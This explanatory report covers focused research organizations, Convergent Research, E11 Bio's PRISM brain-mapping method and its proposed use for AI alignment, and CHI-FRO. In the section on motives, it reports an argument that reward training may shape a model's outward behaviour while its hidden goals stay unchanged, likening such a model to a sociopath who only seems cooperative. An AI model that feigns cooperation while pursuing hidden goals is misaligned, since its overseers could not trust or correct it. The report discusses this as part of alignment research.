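# Focused research organizations, and which AI alignment and verification projects suit them

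## What a focused research organization is

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit with one full-time team, a fixed term and a defined tool, dataset or system to build for others to use. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, who had worked together on brain mapping at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed the form to the US government in 2020. Most FROs today come from Convergent Research, a US non-profit that Marblestone co-founded in 2021 to design, launch and oversee them. FROs work on subjects ranging from ocean chemistry to software for mathematics. Each is organized like a young technology company, with a chief executive, a single product, and engineers and managers working alongside scientists.

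A focused research organization is usually larger than a university laboratory and much smaller than a particle accelerator. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025), an account of Convergent's first four years, gives the usual size as 10 to 30 full-time employees and $20–50 million over three to seven years. (Anastasia Gamick is Convergent's president and another of its founders.) The original 2020 proposal had $25–75 million over five to seven years. The figures may change further, as Convergent's first two British FROs, announced in April (Convergent Research, 2026), started on initial awards of £14 million and £7 million.

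A mid-range organization with $30 million and 20 people for five years can spend $300,000 per person-year. That has to cover rent, equipment, supplies, computing and administration as well as salaries, but it leaves room to pay engineers roughly what a company would. A large team with a long term needs a budget near the top of the range, because $20 million spread over 30 people and seven years comes to about $95,000 per person-year for all expenses.

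Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, proposed a budget of $5–15 million a year for an FRO, which they put at roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. They gave no figure for the grant, but their ratio implies $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, enough to pay two to five people at $300,000 each. A professor with such a grant also teaches, holds other grants, and supervises students. By contrast, Rodriques and Marblestone insisted that an FRO's core staff work there full-time, with professors as advisers at most.

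### Why the gap exists

Scientific progress is often held up by the lack of a tool. Marblestone and Gamick's favourite example is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and whole fields of biology developed using the cheap data. Many such tools are public goods, meaning many people can use them at once and it is hard to charge for them, so markets supply too little. The case for FROs rests on the claim that universities, investors and governments each have reasons not to build these tools.

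University scientists build careers on papers and grants in their own names. A professor wins a grant to study a question, and students and junior researchers do most of the work, each needing a publication to get the next job. This system is poorly suited to building, for example, a microscope that works the same way every day for strangers in other cities. Somebody has to write the manual, fix the software and rerun the same calibration for months, and none of that produces a paper. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) argues more generally that academic incentives disfavour medium and large teams across disciplines, and projects with little chance of publishable results. Students are also the wrong workforce for such projects. Convergent Research's *Get involved* page for applicants names two signs that a project has outgrown a laboratory: it needs many engineers or other non-trainees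 at industry wages, or it involves a great deal of unpublishable work. Grants add to the problem, according to *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022), which criticizes those from the two main US civilian science funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, for narrow milestones, heavy reporting and weak support for risky research.

Companies have the teams, but they need revenue, and some research tools can't earn back what they cost to develop. *A New Model for Science* (Cvitkovic, Marblestone and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of the Neuropixels probe, which records from brain cells, the TensorFlow library for machine learning, and UK Biobank, a store of health and genetic data on almost 500,000 people. Thousands of laboratories use them, but each cost far more to develop than its makers could have recovered by selling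 it to academics and small startups. Some projects would also take too long for investors. A standard venture capital fund has ten years to invest its money and return the profits, while a trial of, say, spreading crushed minerals to absorb carbon dioxide could take decades.

All three of these examples exist and no FRO made any of them, so projects in this gap do sometimes get built without one. Google built TensorFlow and gave it away, and UK Biobank is an independent charity that, according to the paper, runs much like a startup. Rodriques and Marblestone made a better claim in 2020, that FRO-like bodies had appeared only occasionally and by a different route each time, with no regular way for a team with a good idea to start one. Convergent sometimes goes further and describes its output as things that nobody else would have produced, but it has supported this with its own judgement,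 not a comparison.

Governments do build some very large shared tools, and the standard example is the Human Genome Project. Marblestone and Gamick call such megaprojects "rare one-offs". They are rare partly because someone has to plan them first, and that work doesn't advance a researcher's career. Marblestone (2025) recounts in *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* that the genome project grew out of a series of meetings at Cold Spring Harbor in the 1980s, and adds that researchers now mostly do this sort of planning as a labour of love between grant deadlines. Politics also makes them rare. When Rodriques and Marblestone wrote, anything resembling an FRO needed its own approval from Congress, as with the five quantum research centres that the National Quantum Initiative Act placed inside the national laboratories at $25 million a year each. Research agencies such as DARPA, the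 US defence research agency, move faster, but they coordinate teams that stay in their own universities and firms and work on separate pieces of the problem, whereas an FRO puts everyone in one organization under one boss.

That leaves private donors, and here the advocates disagree a little. One argument, in a text that the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, helped to publish, is that philanthropists care about their legacy and want to fund things that last, so they hesitate over research organizations that make public goods. By that reasoning, a body that plans to close in five years should appeal to them even less. Cvitkovic and colleagues thought a fixed term would appeal to donors, because the request is clear and bounded and the donor knows that the organization won't keep coming back for money or slowly turn into an institution whose only purpose is to sustain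 itself. The record since 2021 favours this second view, at least among donors interested in science and technology.

### From a thesis chapter to a dozen organizations

The idea came from frustration with brain mapping. In 2014 Marblestone joined the MIT laboratory of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, where he, Rodriques and another doctoral student, Andrew Payne, kept trying to start projects too big for one laboratory. Rodriques ended his 2019 thesis with a chapter on the need for a new structure, which he later described to MIT (2025) as "like a company, but nonprofit and dedicated to science". Marblestone then spent part of 2020 on a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, interviewing researchers in dozens of other fields, and heard the same complaint in most of them. He worked with Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official whom the group had met through MIT.

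The policy memo of 24 September 2020, addressed to the winner of that year's presidential election, proposed 16 FROs, four a year, at a total cost of about $1 billion. A programme manager with wide discretion could choose them, as at DARPA, instead of a peer review committee. Each FRO had to be transformative, meaning that it should make later research cheaper, faster or more reliable. It also had to be focused, with a concrete design goal and a limited life, and would be renewed only in exceptional cases.

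Private funding came first. On 12 October 2021 Schmidt Futures (2021), the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, launched Convergent Research with two FROs: E11 Bio, which builds tools for mapping brain wiring, and Cultivarium, which makes neglected microbes usable in the laboratory. In 2022 *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a comment in *Nature*, brought the proposal to a wider scientific readership. By that August there were three FROs, all in the United States and all funded by philanthropy. Government funding on a larger scale took longer. The National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a pilot programme for independent research organizations, in late 2025, more than five years after the memo.

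By April 2026 Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States and two in Britain. According to Convergent Research's *About us*, funding totals almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions, among them the Wellcome Trust, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the OpenAI Foundation and two US government bodies. If all of it reached the twelve organizations, they received a little over $30 million each on average, which is within the usual range. Marblestone moved from chief executive to an advisory role on 1 December 2026, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

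### How Convergent finds projects, and what it turns away

Besides considering proposals, Convergent's staff survey a field by asking researchers which missing tool or dataset holds everyone up. They also run workshops, fellowships and white paper competitions to get the answers in writing. In his guide to this work, which he calls road-mapping, Marblestone recommends topics where nearly everybody in the field agrees that reaching the goal would change things but they disagree about whether anyone can reach it soon. The goal also has to be exact. "Work on Alzheimer's" is too broad, whereas mapping every connection in a mouse brain for a large but reasonable sum is specific enough to do calculations about. The group then looks for physical or financial limits on each route, and for ways around them.

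In April 2025 Convergent published the results of many such conversations online as the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*. The map pairs each "gap", a bottleneck in research, with "foundational capabilities", the mid-sized tools or datasets that might remove it, and lists who is already working on them. The accompanying notes, Convergent Research's *About*, say that the map covers 20 fields and do not claim that it is complete or ranked. That caution is justified, because the entries vary widely. Some describe a plausible FRO, such as a systematic map of which drugs act on which targets in the body. Others are wishes (cryosleep for interstellar travel) or policies (taxes on revenue that AI generates) that no team of 20 could deliver.

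Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 missing capabilities across science suit an FRO, though this is only an early impression from their road-mapping. At $30 million each, FROs for all of them would cost $3–6 billion, roughly eight to fifteen times what Convergent has raised in total.

A proposal begins as a few pages. Convergent's staff read it, consult specialists and talk with the proposers. If the idea looks right, they check whether any funder in their network wants it. If one does, they help the founders write a long technical plan, with milestones and a scheme for getting the product into use, which outside experts review. Convergent matches teams with donors rather than funding FROs itself, so a strong proposal fails if no donor is interested. A gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new organization. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge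 FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from late 2025, Rodriques described the process as somewhat ad hoc match-making and hoped that government agencies would hold regular open calls instead. One such call has already taken place, with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It drew nearly 100 applications. Five founding teams went on to a six-month residency, and two FROs had come out of it by April 2026.

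The rejections are more instructive than the criteria. In its advice to applicants Convergent Research describes four proposals that it sees too often:

- A professor wants to do what the laboratory already does, with more money. If a laboratory can do the project, it should.
- Somebody wants to put 20 excellent researchers in a building and let each follow their own curiosity. That wastes the one thing an FRO is good at, which is many kinds of specialist working on a single system.
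- A founder has a startup idea and would like donors to pay for it. Venture capital is far more plentiful than philanthropic money for science, so a project that can survive as a company ought to be one.
- A team wants to attack the most famous problem in its field head-on. FROs exist to speed up everyone else's work, and the most useful contribution may be a dull piece of infrastructure.

Convergent has also ruled out three or four possible FROs because of their risks to society. In the 2025 interview, Marblestone said he wants to hear from founders what they will build, why it would be massively better than what exists, and how it would reach wide use. A proposal to "investigate a question" or to form a strong collaboration fails because it doesn't say what will be built.

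### Milestones

Convergent has changed its mind about fixed, measurable targets, which the early papers included in the definition of an FRO. Cvitkovic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that an FRO sets quantifiable milestones at the outset, that its success or failure depends on meeting them, and that while the strategy may shift, "the goals do not change". The model was DARPA, which writes specific intermediate and final targets into its contracts.

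Three years later Marblestone and Gamick reported that this had not worked well. Nobody could forecast the right milestones years ahead, and the teams learned most from failed attempts. Copying startups didn't help either. A startup can judge its progress by funding rounds, user growth and revenue growth, but a team halfway through building a new kind of microscope has none of those signals.

A set of goals on different timescales replaced the old contract. The longest-term goal is a single stable aim, with targets for the project's effect on the field. At go/no-go points, which are set by date or by result, managers and funders ask whether the project's premise still holds, and may abandon it early. Intermediate milestones build confidence or prompt a change of approach. The nearest goals are quarterly tasks, such as hiring a laboratory manager or rerunning one set of samples, and the team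 revises these near-term plans several times a year. Convergent sits on each FRO's board, deals with funders, and can press for a new direction or a new executive team.

The change is sensible, but it gives up some of the benefits of fixed goals, which Cvitkovic and colleagues defended because they kept teams focused and made projects easy for funders to understand. Once the intermediate goals can move, donors have a harder time telling a wise change of plan from a team quietly abandoning its goals. Discipline then depends mostly on the go/no-go points, and the body best placed to enforce them is the parent organization that chose the project and raised the money for it. Convergent is also looking for ways to start a project with only enough money to tackle its first set of problems, so that a failure would show before the full budget was committed. This conflicts somewhat with the earlier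 advice to fund five years up front so that fundraising doesn't distract founders. Rodriques now treats the five years as a guideline and tells founders to publish early and talk to funders often, even when they don't yet need money, because that is how they find out whether the work is any good.

### Three ways to end

In 2020, Rodriques and Marblestone argued that a fixed term prevents mission creep and keeps an organization from growing old. The ending needs planning, because a dataset nobody hosts or a program nobody maintains soon becomes useless. Convergent therefore asks each team early on which kind of permanent home its product should have, and labels the options with internet suffixes. In a ".org" ending, a lasting foundation takes over the work. In a ".gov" ending, the work becomes a service that the state supports. In a ".com" ending, a company takes it on, perhaps one founded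 by the FRO's own staff. A team can combine these endings, and under any commercial plan academics and non-profits keep free use of the technology for research.

The choice depends on who will use what the FRO builds. Open software can spread from one user to the next, as the proof assistant Lean has among mathematicians. A method for mapping brains might be absorbed into a much larger government project, and a laboratory technique might do best as a paid service. In every case the team has to find users while it is still building, which academic scientists rarely have to do. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts to advise on this and make introductions.

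Marblestone thinks people should wait about ten years before judging FROs, and should then consider the companies, partnerships and larger programmes that follow as well as the tools. The first two FROs launched in 2021, so by his standard they should not be judged until about 2031. In the 2025 interview, Rodriques still called the model an experiment, "or really many experiments".

### Who would take the job

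Early on, the founders feared that good people wouldn't join. An FRO lasts about five years, offers neither a professor's tenure nor a startup employee's shares, and asks scientists to give up choosing their own questions.

Convergent says that FROs did attract strong people. Marblestone and Gamick report founders and staff who had led large projects elsewhere, helped to start corporate laboratories or chaired academic departments, and they mention Nobel laureates who asked whether the model would suit a project of theirs. Convergent tells candidates that if an FRO succeeds, its staff will probably be the world's experts in the field it opens up. Convergent is describing its own recruitment and gives no figures for refused offers or early departures, but a dozen staffed organizations do show that FROs can recruit. Marblestone and Gamick also report that FROs struggle to compete with big technology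 companies for some senior, highly paid posts, which matters for work on AI. Management was a more common problem. Some founders found it hard to decide quickly, to release things before they felt perfect, or to run a growing staff, none of which graduate school teaches. Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience.

### AI alignment and formal verification

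AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of it is ordinary research, with no agreed method or obvious finished product, and Convergent directs people to universities for that kind of work. But some of it needs instruments and data that many groups could share. Marblestone and Gamick list the control of AI systems among the urgent problems for which Convergent is considering FROs, and one argument for brain-mapping organizations like E11 Bio is that knowing how brains produce motives could help with alignment.

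Formal verification means writing a machine-checked proof that a program or theorem meets an exact statement, which for a program is called its specification. A sorting routine's specification might require that the output contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Unlike testing, which tries the routine on some lists, a proof covers every list. The proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification, so a program with a careless specification can still do harm. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, software that checks each step, and Convergent chose to support one called Lean. Marblestone and Gamick say they began with a hunch that better infrastructure for mathematics would be widely useful. They now also see a use for it in AI systems that help prove theorems about software, making the software more secure.

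## E11 Bio and brain maps for AI alignment

E11 Bio, one of the first two organizations that Convergent launched, develops cheaper ways to map which brain cells connect to which. Researchers call this field connectomics and a finished map a connectome. Andrew Payne, one of the MIT students whose plans had outgrown Ed Boyden's laboratory, leads the organization from Alameda, California. Deep Tech Week's *E11 Bio*, an entry in an events directory, estimates that it has 11 to 20 employees. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt among the donors and describes mainly scientific and medical aims. But Payne and Marblestone have also argued that maps of mammal brains would help with AI alignment. That argument depends on whole-brain maps becoming affordable, which is still a long way off.

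### Why a brain map costs so much

A neuron's branches are so thin and tightly packed that an ordinary light microscope blurs them together. Electron microscopes can separate them, but electrons don't penetrate far into tissue. Researchers therefore cut the brain into ultra-thin slices, photograph every slice, stack the images by computer and follow each branch from one slice to the next. Sydney Brenner's group did this for a microscopic worm with 302 neurons and published the map in 1986, after more than ten years of work.

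Larger brains are much harder to map, as Balwit explains in *Barcoding Brains*. Mapping the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons took over a decade and more than $40 million, and researchers finished in 2024. A mouse has about 70 million neurons in 500 cubic millimetres of brain, roughly 500 times the largest volume anyone had imaged with an electron microscope. Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take about 20 microscopes running day and night, each costing several million dollars. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, has estimated that one mouse connectome would take about 15 years and cost $10 billion.

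Most of that money would go on correcting mistakes. The software that traces neurons sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to find and fix these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* that about 1,500 neurons needed more than a million corrections in one recent map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need more than 45 billion. Lost slices also cause problems, and they forced the team that made the cubic-millimetre map to reconstruct the volume in separate blocks.

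*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the Wellcome figures to show what each step would cost and how much Payne expected E11's method, PRISM, to save. The last column applies those savings to his costs to give the cost of each step with PRISM.

| Step | Cost with electron microscopes | Saving Payne expects | Cost after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 10 times cheaper | $30 million |
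| Aligning the images and tracing by software | $800 million | 10 to 100 times cheaper | $8–80 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | almost all of it | near zero, if the software rarely needs help |

The remaining $38–110 million is about a hundredth of Wellcome's $10 billion, which matches E11's stated goal of a hundredfold cut. That cut requires all three savings, since eliminating proofreading costs alone would still leave $1.1 billion. Payne's proofreading figures are also rough. His rate of $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years comes to $14–30 billion, well above the range he gives for the total.

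### How PRISM works

Payne compares tracing neurons to reading a subway map in black and white. Where lines cross, a passenger can't tell which track belongs to which route without colours. Since 2007, neuroscientists have coloured neurons by making them produce random mixtures of fluorescent proteins, but microscopes can distinguish at most a few hundred hues. RNA strands can label far more cells, but they don't fill the cell, so they can't be used to trace its outline. PRISM (Protein-barcode Reconstruction via Iterative Staining with Molecular annotations) uses proteins that fill the cell and come in many combinations.

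E11 made 18 versions of green fluorescent protein, which spreads throughout a neuron, and put a different short tag on the end of each. A separate harmless virus carries the gene for each version into cells. Researchers inject a mixture of all 18 viruses into a mouse's brain, and each neuron that takes them up receives a random selection and makes the matching proteins. One neuron might have tags 3, 7, 12 and 15, and its neighbour tags 2 and 7. Since each tag is either present or absent, 18 tags allow 2^18 − 1, or 262,143, combinations, which E11 calls barcodes.

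At least three weeks later, the researchers remove the brain and cut it into slices 50 microns (0.05 millimetres) thick. They soak each slice in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells to five times its original size in every direction and pulls the proteins apart evenly. A light microscope can then resolve details that were previously too close together, down to synapses, the junctions between neurons.

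To read the tags, the researchers use a different antibody that sticks to each one, and dyes that make the antibodies glow. A microscope can separate only a handful of dyes at once, so the team stains the slice for a few tags, photographs it, strips the antibodies off with a hot solution and stains for the next few. The pilot study took 12 rounds of imaging and 8 of stripping to cover all 18 tags and 5 natural proteins that mark synapses. The team stained for one tag repeatedly over many rounds so that software could line up the images.

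Software does the last step. Neural networks clean up the tag signal, then use the shape of a branch and its tags to judge where one cell ends and the next begins. E11 set up this stage to prefer splits over merges, because a false merge mixes two barcodes and makes both useless. A second program then calculates the average barcode of each fragment and joins nearby fragments whose barcodes match. E11 calls this "self-correcting". For example, if a branch disappears into a patch of damaged tissue and comes out a few microns further on, the tags on the two sides show that they belong together.

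### The pilot study

E11 announced the results on 1 October 2025. Sam Rodriques's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London led the imaging, while E11 led the development of the method and analysed the data. Together they mapped about 10 million cubic microns of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. That volume is equal to a cube about 0.2 millimetres on a side.

Park and colleagues found at least one tag in 146 (49%) of the volume's 298 cell bodies, with an average of about four. Of those 146, 80% had a combination unique within the volume, and most of the duplicates had only one tag. The team then simulated a typical injection, which labels about a million cells, and predicted roughly 100,000 different barcodes, which is the source of E11's figure of 100,000. An average barcode would therefore belong to ten cells. This does little harm within a small region, because the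 software compares only nearby fragments. For a whole brain, the team suggests increasing the number of tags from 18 to 30, enough for about a billion combinations.

The main measure of accuracy was how far the software could follow a branch before making a mistake, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Using only the green fluorescence, which looks the same in every tagged cell, the software scored 0.046. With the tags it scored 0.18, about four times as high, and the result needed 690 corrections instead of 1,466. Matching fragments by their tags then raised the score from 0.446 to 0.610 in a smaller test region. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reports an eightfold overall gain. The two ratios multiply to only a little over five, so the eightfold figure must come from a different pairing of tests.

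Whichever figure is right, it measures an improvement over single-colour light microscopy. E11 did not compare PRISM with electron microscopy on the same tissue, so the result doesn't establish an eightfold saving over the current method. The figure also covers only tagged neurons. Half the cell bodies had no tags, and a connectome has to include every neuron. Park and colleagues propose combining the tags with stains that reveal the outlines of all cells, but they had not yet done this.

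The evidence on damaged tissue is also mixed. The software rejoined real branches across gaps of a few microns, but the team relied on simulations for gaps of up to hundreds of microns. In the simulations, matching was less reliable across wider gaps and more reliable with more tags.

PRISM already provides direct information about molecules, which electron microscopy can't. The five extra stains let the team locate about 9 million synapses and tell the ones that excite a neuron from the ones that inhibit it. The software scored 0.85 out of 1 at assigning synapses to the right neuron, judged against human annotators. The team also found that thorny excrescences, which are unusually large, knobbly connection points on some neurons in this region, tend to be similar in size when they are close together on a branch.

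E11 released nearly everything another laboratory would need to repeat this. According to E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology*, academics and non-profits can order the DNA for the tags from the DNA repository Addgene. Volara, the software for processing large image volumes, is open source, and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, hosts the raw images, the traced neurons and the data for training the networks. The only special equipment a laboratory needs is a fluorescence microscope. This is a real product by the standard of an FRO, though it will take time to see how many laboratories use it.

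### Where E11 stands in late 2026

A mouse brain is 50,000 times the size of the pilot volume. In December 2024 Payne planned to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold a year. Five such increases would multiply the volume by 100,000, enough to cover a whole mouse brain within five years. On that schedule, E11 should by now be imaging about one cubic millimetre.

E11 has published nothing close to that. Its home page, *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*, still showed the pilot volume in July 2026. In May, the newest post on its blog was from the previous October, and in August the paper by Park and colleagues was still a preprint. The team may have larger datasets that it hasn't released, but it hasn't publicly shown any of the tenfold steps. E11 started in 2021 according to Convergent and in 2022 according to Balwit, so much of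 an FRO's normal lifespan has already passed.

The cost target is harder to meet. Balwit reports that E11 expects to deliver a mouse connectome, with partners, for $100 million, which requires cutting human corrections by a factor of a hundred or more. In the pilot, the barcodes roughly halved corrections before the matching step. Payne and colleagues say that matching improved every measure by a further two to four times, which would make the total reduction four to eight times. Payne also estimated that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so E11 would have to compress them as they came off the microscopes.

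Meanwhile, electron microscopy has kept improving for small brains. Google, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and other partners have mapped the brain and central nervous system of a male fly, according to Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026). Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, now wants to make that kind of imaging available across biology (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, The Transmitter, 2026). Others are trying protein barcodes too. *Synaptic MEMOIR*, a preprint on one such method, gives the same reason as E11 for using them, which is that electron microscopy, the main alternative, is hard to scale past a cubic millimetre.

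### What a map could teach about motives

Marblestone and Payne made the alignment case for brain maps in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an August 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They wanted Congress to fund a new FRO that would use E11's technology to map five brains.

AI companies shape their models partly through reward signals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Marblestone and Payne think this changes the model's outward behaviour but may leave its internal goals unchanged. They compare such a model to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative without caring about anyone.

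Mammals also learn from rewards, but much of what they find rewarding is built in. Structures deep in the brain produce several, sometimes competing, reward signals that draw an animal towards bonding, parenting and play. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* follows the researcher Steven Byrnes in describing the brain as two systems. One learns from experience, much as a neural network does. The other, the "steering" system, is mostly hardwired and sets the learning system's goals.

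Evolution built the steering system before the animal had learned anything, so it can't contain a description of a particular mate or pup. Yet its signals somehow become attached to those individuals once the animal has learned to recognize them. AI developers face a similar problem, because they would like to fix a system's motives in advance and have them apply correctly to concepts the system learns later. If researchers understood how the brain does this, they might be able to imitate the mechanism while choosing different goals, since an animal's drives include aggression and shouldn't all be copied.

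Nobody has mapped the complete reward circuitry of any mammal. The cubic-millimetre maps made so far come from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and miss the deeper structures involved in reward. Marblestone and Payne therefore proposed the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, which would map a male and a female mouse and three species with contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies. Comparing the species should show which circuits they all share and which go with a particular way of life. The initiative would not map a human brain. Forrest Collman, who worked on the mouse cortex map, told The New York Times (2025) that doing so felt "outside the range of what is possible".

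The plan would cost $150 million over five years, with $50 million for microscopes, robots and storage and $100 million for running costs. The first year would produce a pilot volume of 10 cubic millimetres, and the second a complete male mouse. The third would produce detailed labelling of the reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories, and the fourth would cover the other three species. Marblestone and Payne give no date for the female mouse. The fifth year would be spent finishing the data and opening the facility to outside users.

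This budget assumes a lot of progress. It allows $30 million per brain, less than a third of the price E11 hoped to reach for one mouse within five years, and the first pilot volume would be a thousand times larger than E11's. The essay says the technology is ready for another FRO to apply, but the preprint that followed a few weeks later described a method that had tagged half the neurons in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. The plan also says little about the step that matters most for alignment, getting from a circuit to a training method. For this step it proposes a public hackathon in the fourth year, where alignment researchers would search the maps for steering circuits, and a workshop with government agencies in the fifth.

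### Objections

Many neuroscientists doubt that wiring reveals function. Balwit quotes the neurotechnologist Patrick Mineault, who points out that synapses change over time and that their shape doesn't always show how strong they are. Social motives may be especially hard to infer from wiring, because oxytocin and similar molecules spread through brain tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor, whether or not a synapse connects it to the cell that released them. Researchers have long linked pair bonding in prairie voles to the location of those receptors, which a plain wiring diagram would omit.

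The best reply is a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which researchers at Janelia and the University of Tübingen built from the wiring of about 45,000 neurons. It predicted how those neurons respond. The wiring didn't include the strength of each connection, so the researchers estimated the strengths by training the model to detect motion. This worked because they had a good idea of what the fly's visual system does. Nobody can yet describe the job of a bonding or parenting circuit as precisely, and how brains balance competing rewards is poorly understood, even according to an article in The Transmitter that supports neuroscience for AI safety. PRISM partly answers the objection about chemistry, because the same staining rounds could locate receptors as well as tags. Meridial, a British FRO that Convergent Research and ARIA launched in April 2026, will map connectivity in living brains,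 which should help relate wiring to activity. A connectome is probably necessary for understanding these circuits in detail, but that understanding would also take years of experiments.

If Congress had funded the initiative in time for a start in January 2027, the first mouse brain map would be ready at the end of 2028 and the full set at the end of 2031. On the shorter forecasts of AI progress, developers would by then have built the systems that the maps were meant to improve. Marblestone and Payne wrote in 2025 that there was still time for new approaches, but much of their argument concerned AI agents working on long tasks "in the coming years", and such agents are already in wide use.

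One reply is that useful results would come early, since the plan would release its pilot volume after a year and label the reward circuits in the third year. A smaller project could also map only the hypothalamus and its neighbours, where many of the steering circuits are, although it would lose the long connections to other regions. AI may also speed up the work, as better software would reduce proofreading, and Park and colleagues expect AI protein design to supply more tags. The physical steps are harder to speed up, because a mouse needs weeks to produce the proteins and each slice goes through a dozen rounds of imaging. The case for brain maps is stronger if alignment remains unsolved long after powerful systems exist, and weaker if the important choices come in the next two or three years.

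The last worry is that the same knowledge would make AI more capable as well as safer. In the roadmap, Payne says that a mouse connectome could help give AI human-like abilities such as continual learning and energy efficiency, and looks forward to recreating creativity and curiosity in machines. E11 also publishes its data openly, so it cannot control who uses the results or for what purpose.

Supporters can reply that AI companies are advancing quickly without any brain maps, so a connectome would add little to their speed, whereas the design of motives has had far less attention. Byrnes's division of the brain also suggests limiting the risk by studying the steering system and leaving the learning system alone. But his work complicates the essay's argument. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* summarizes his revised series, which is mainly about future systems that learn as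 brains do, with an explicit reward function that somebody has to design. He doesn't think today's language models are like this. If he is right, the maps would be most useful for an AI that doesn't exist yet, and a whole-brain map, which includes the learning system, might help someone build it. A project that took this seriously would map the steering regions first and think carefully before releasing a map of the cortex, but the essay proposes to publish everything.

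### CHI-FRO

Convergent Research has incubated a second organization that studies minds partly for the sake of AI, CHI-FRO, which it lists with E11 under artificial intelligence. CHI-FRO was founded in 2023 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and works on software models of how people think. According to Convergent Research's *CHI-FRO*, the organization wants these models to explain how the brain works and to become the standard across the field. It hopes they will be useful in mental health, education and economics, and will lead to AI that is more human-like and better for people. CHI-FRO has more recently operated through the Probabilistic Computing Foundation.

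CHI FRO says on its website that its main product is Gen, an open-source platform for probabilistic programming, which it is developing while collaborating with MIT's Quest for Intelligence. A probabilistic program describes how hidden causes might produce what someone observes, and the software works backwards from the observations to the likely causes. For example, a model might assume that people choose actions to reach their goals. If someone walked towards a kitchen, the model would assign probabilities to hunger, thirst and a ringing phone, then revise them when the person opened the fridge. Researchers can run such a model, compare its guesses with people's, and change it where they differ. *Scaling Inference Mission*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, describes related work that uses Gen and tries to show how networks of simulated neurons could carry out the same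 calculations.

The work is relevant to alignment because an AI system needs some model of what people want before it can pursue it, and a model that researchers can inspect and test would be easier to trust than one hidden in a neural network. CHI-FRO doesn't make that argument in its public descriptions, which also give no budget, closing date or measurable target. An outsider can check E11's progress in cubic millimetres and dollars per brain, but "models of the human mind" is closer to the sort of broad goal that Marblestone warns against in his road-mapping guide, and a field-wide standard depends on other researchers choosing to adopt it. Gen is a more typical FRO product, since people can download and use it whether or not the larger project succeeds.

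## Other Convergent organizations and how they end

Most of Convergent's other organizations have targets that an outsider could check more easily than CHI-FRO's. Parallel Squared Technology Institute (PTI) wants to make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in a single cell, and EvE Bio is testing approved drugs against a long list of human proteins. Forest Neurotech images the brain with ultrasound, and two of its founders have since started a company with $252 million in funding.

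### Parallel Squared Technology Institute

Two cells with identical genes can behave differently because they contain different amounts of each protein. Biologists would like to measure those amounts in thousands of individual cells. This is hard because a single cell holds very little of most proteins, and no laboratory method can copy proteins the way sequencing laboratories copy DNA. It is also hard because human cells encode more than 20,000 kinds of protein, according to McCarty's *How to Scale Proteomics*, a feature article about PTI.

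The usual instrument is a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules. An enzyme first cuts the proteins into short pieces called peptides. The mixture then passes through a thin column that releases different peptides at different times. The instrument weighs each peptide as it comes out, breaks it up and weighs the fragments, and software matches these weights to known proteins. A run often takes an hour and normally handles one sample, so machine time limits how many cells a laboratory can study.

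Mass tags let researchers analyze several samples in one run. To compare three samples, for example, they attach a small molecule to the peptides in each, using a version with a slightly different weight for each sample, and then mix the samples. The versions behave alike chemically, so a given peptide leaves the column at the same time whichever sample it came from. The instrument registers three signals for that peptide, separated by the known differences in weight between the tags, and the strength of each signal shows how much of the peptide that sample contained.

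*Increasing the throughput of sensitive proteomics by plexDIA* describes this method with three tags. The US National Institutes of Health supported the work, which predates PTI. The researchers measured about 8,000 proteins in each sample using one-hour runs. In single human cells, they measured about 1,000 proteins using roughly five minutes of column time per cell. At that rate, 100,000 cells would take one machine almost a year of continuous running.

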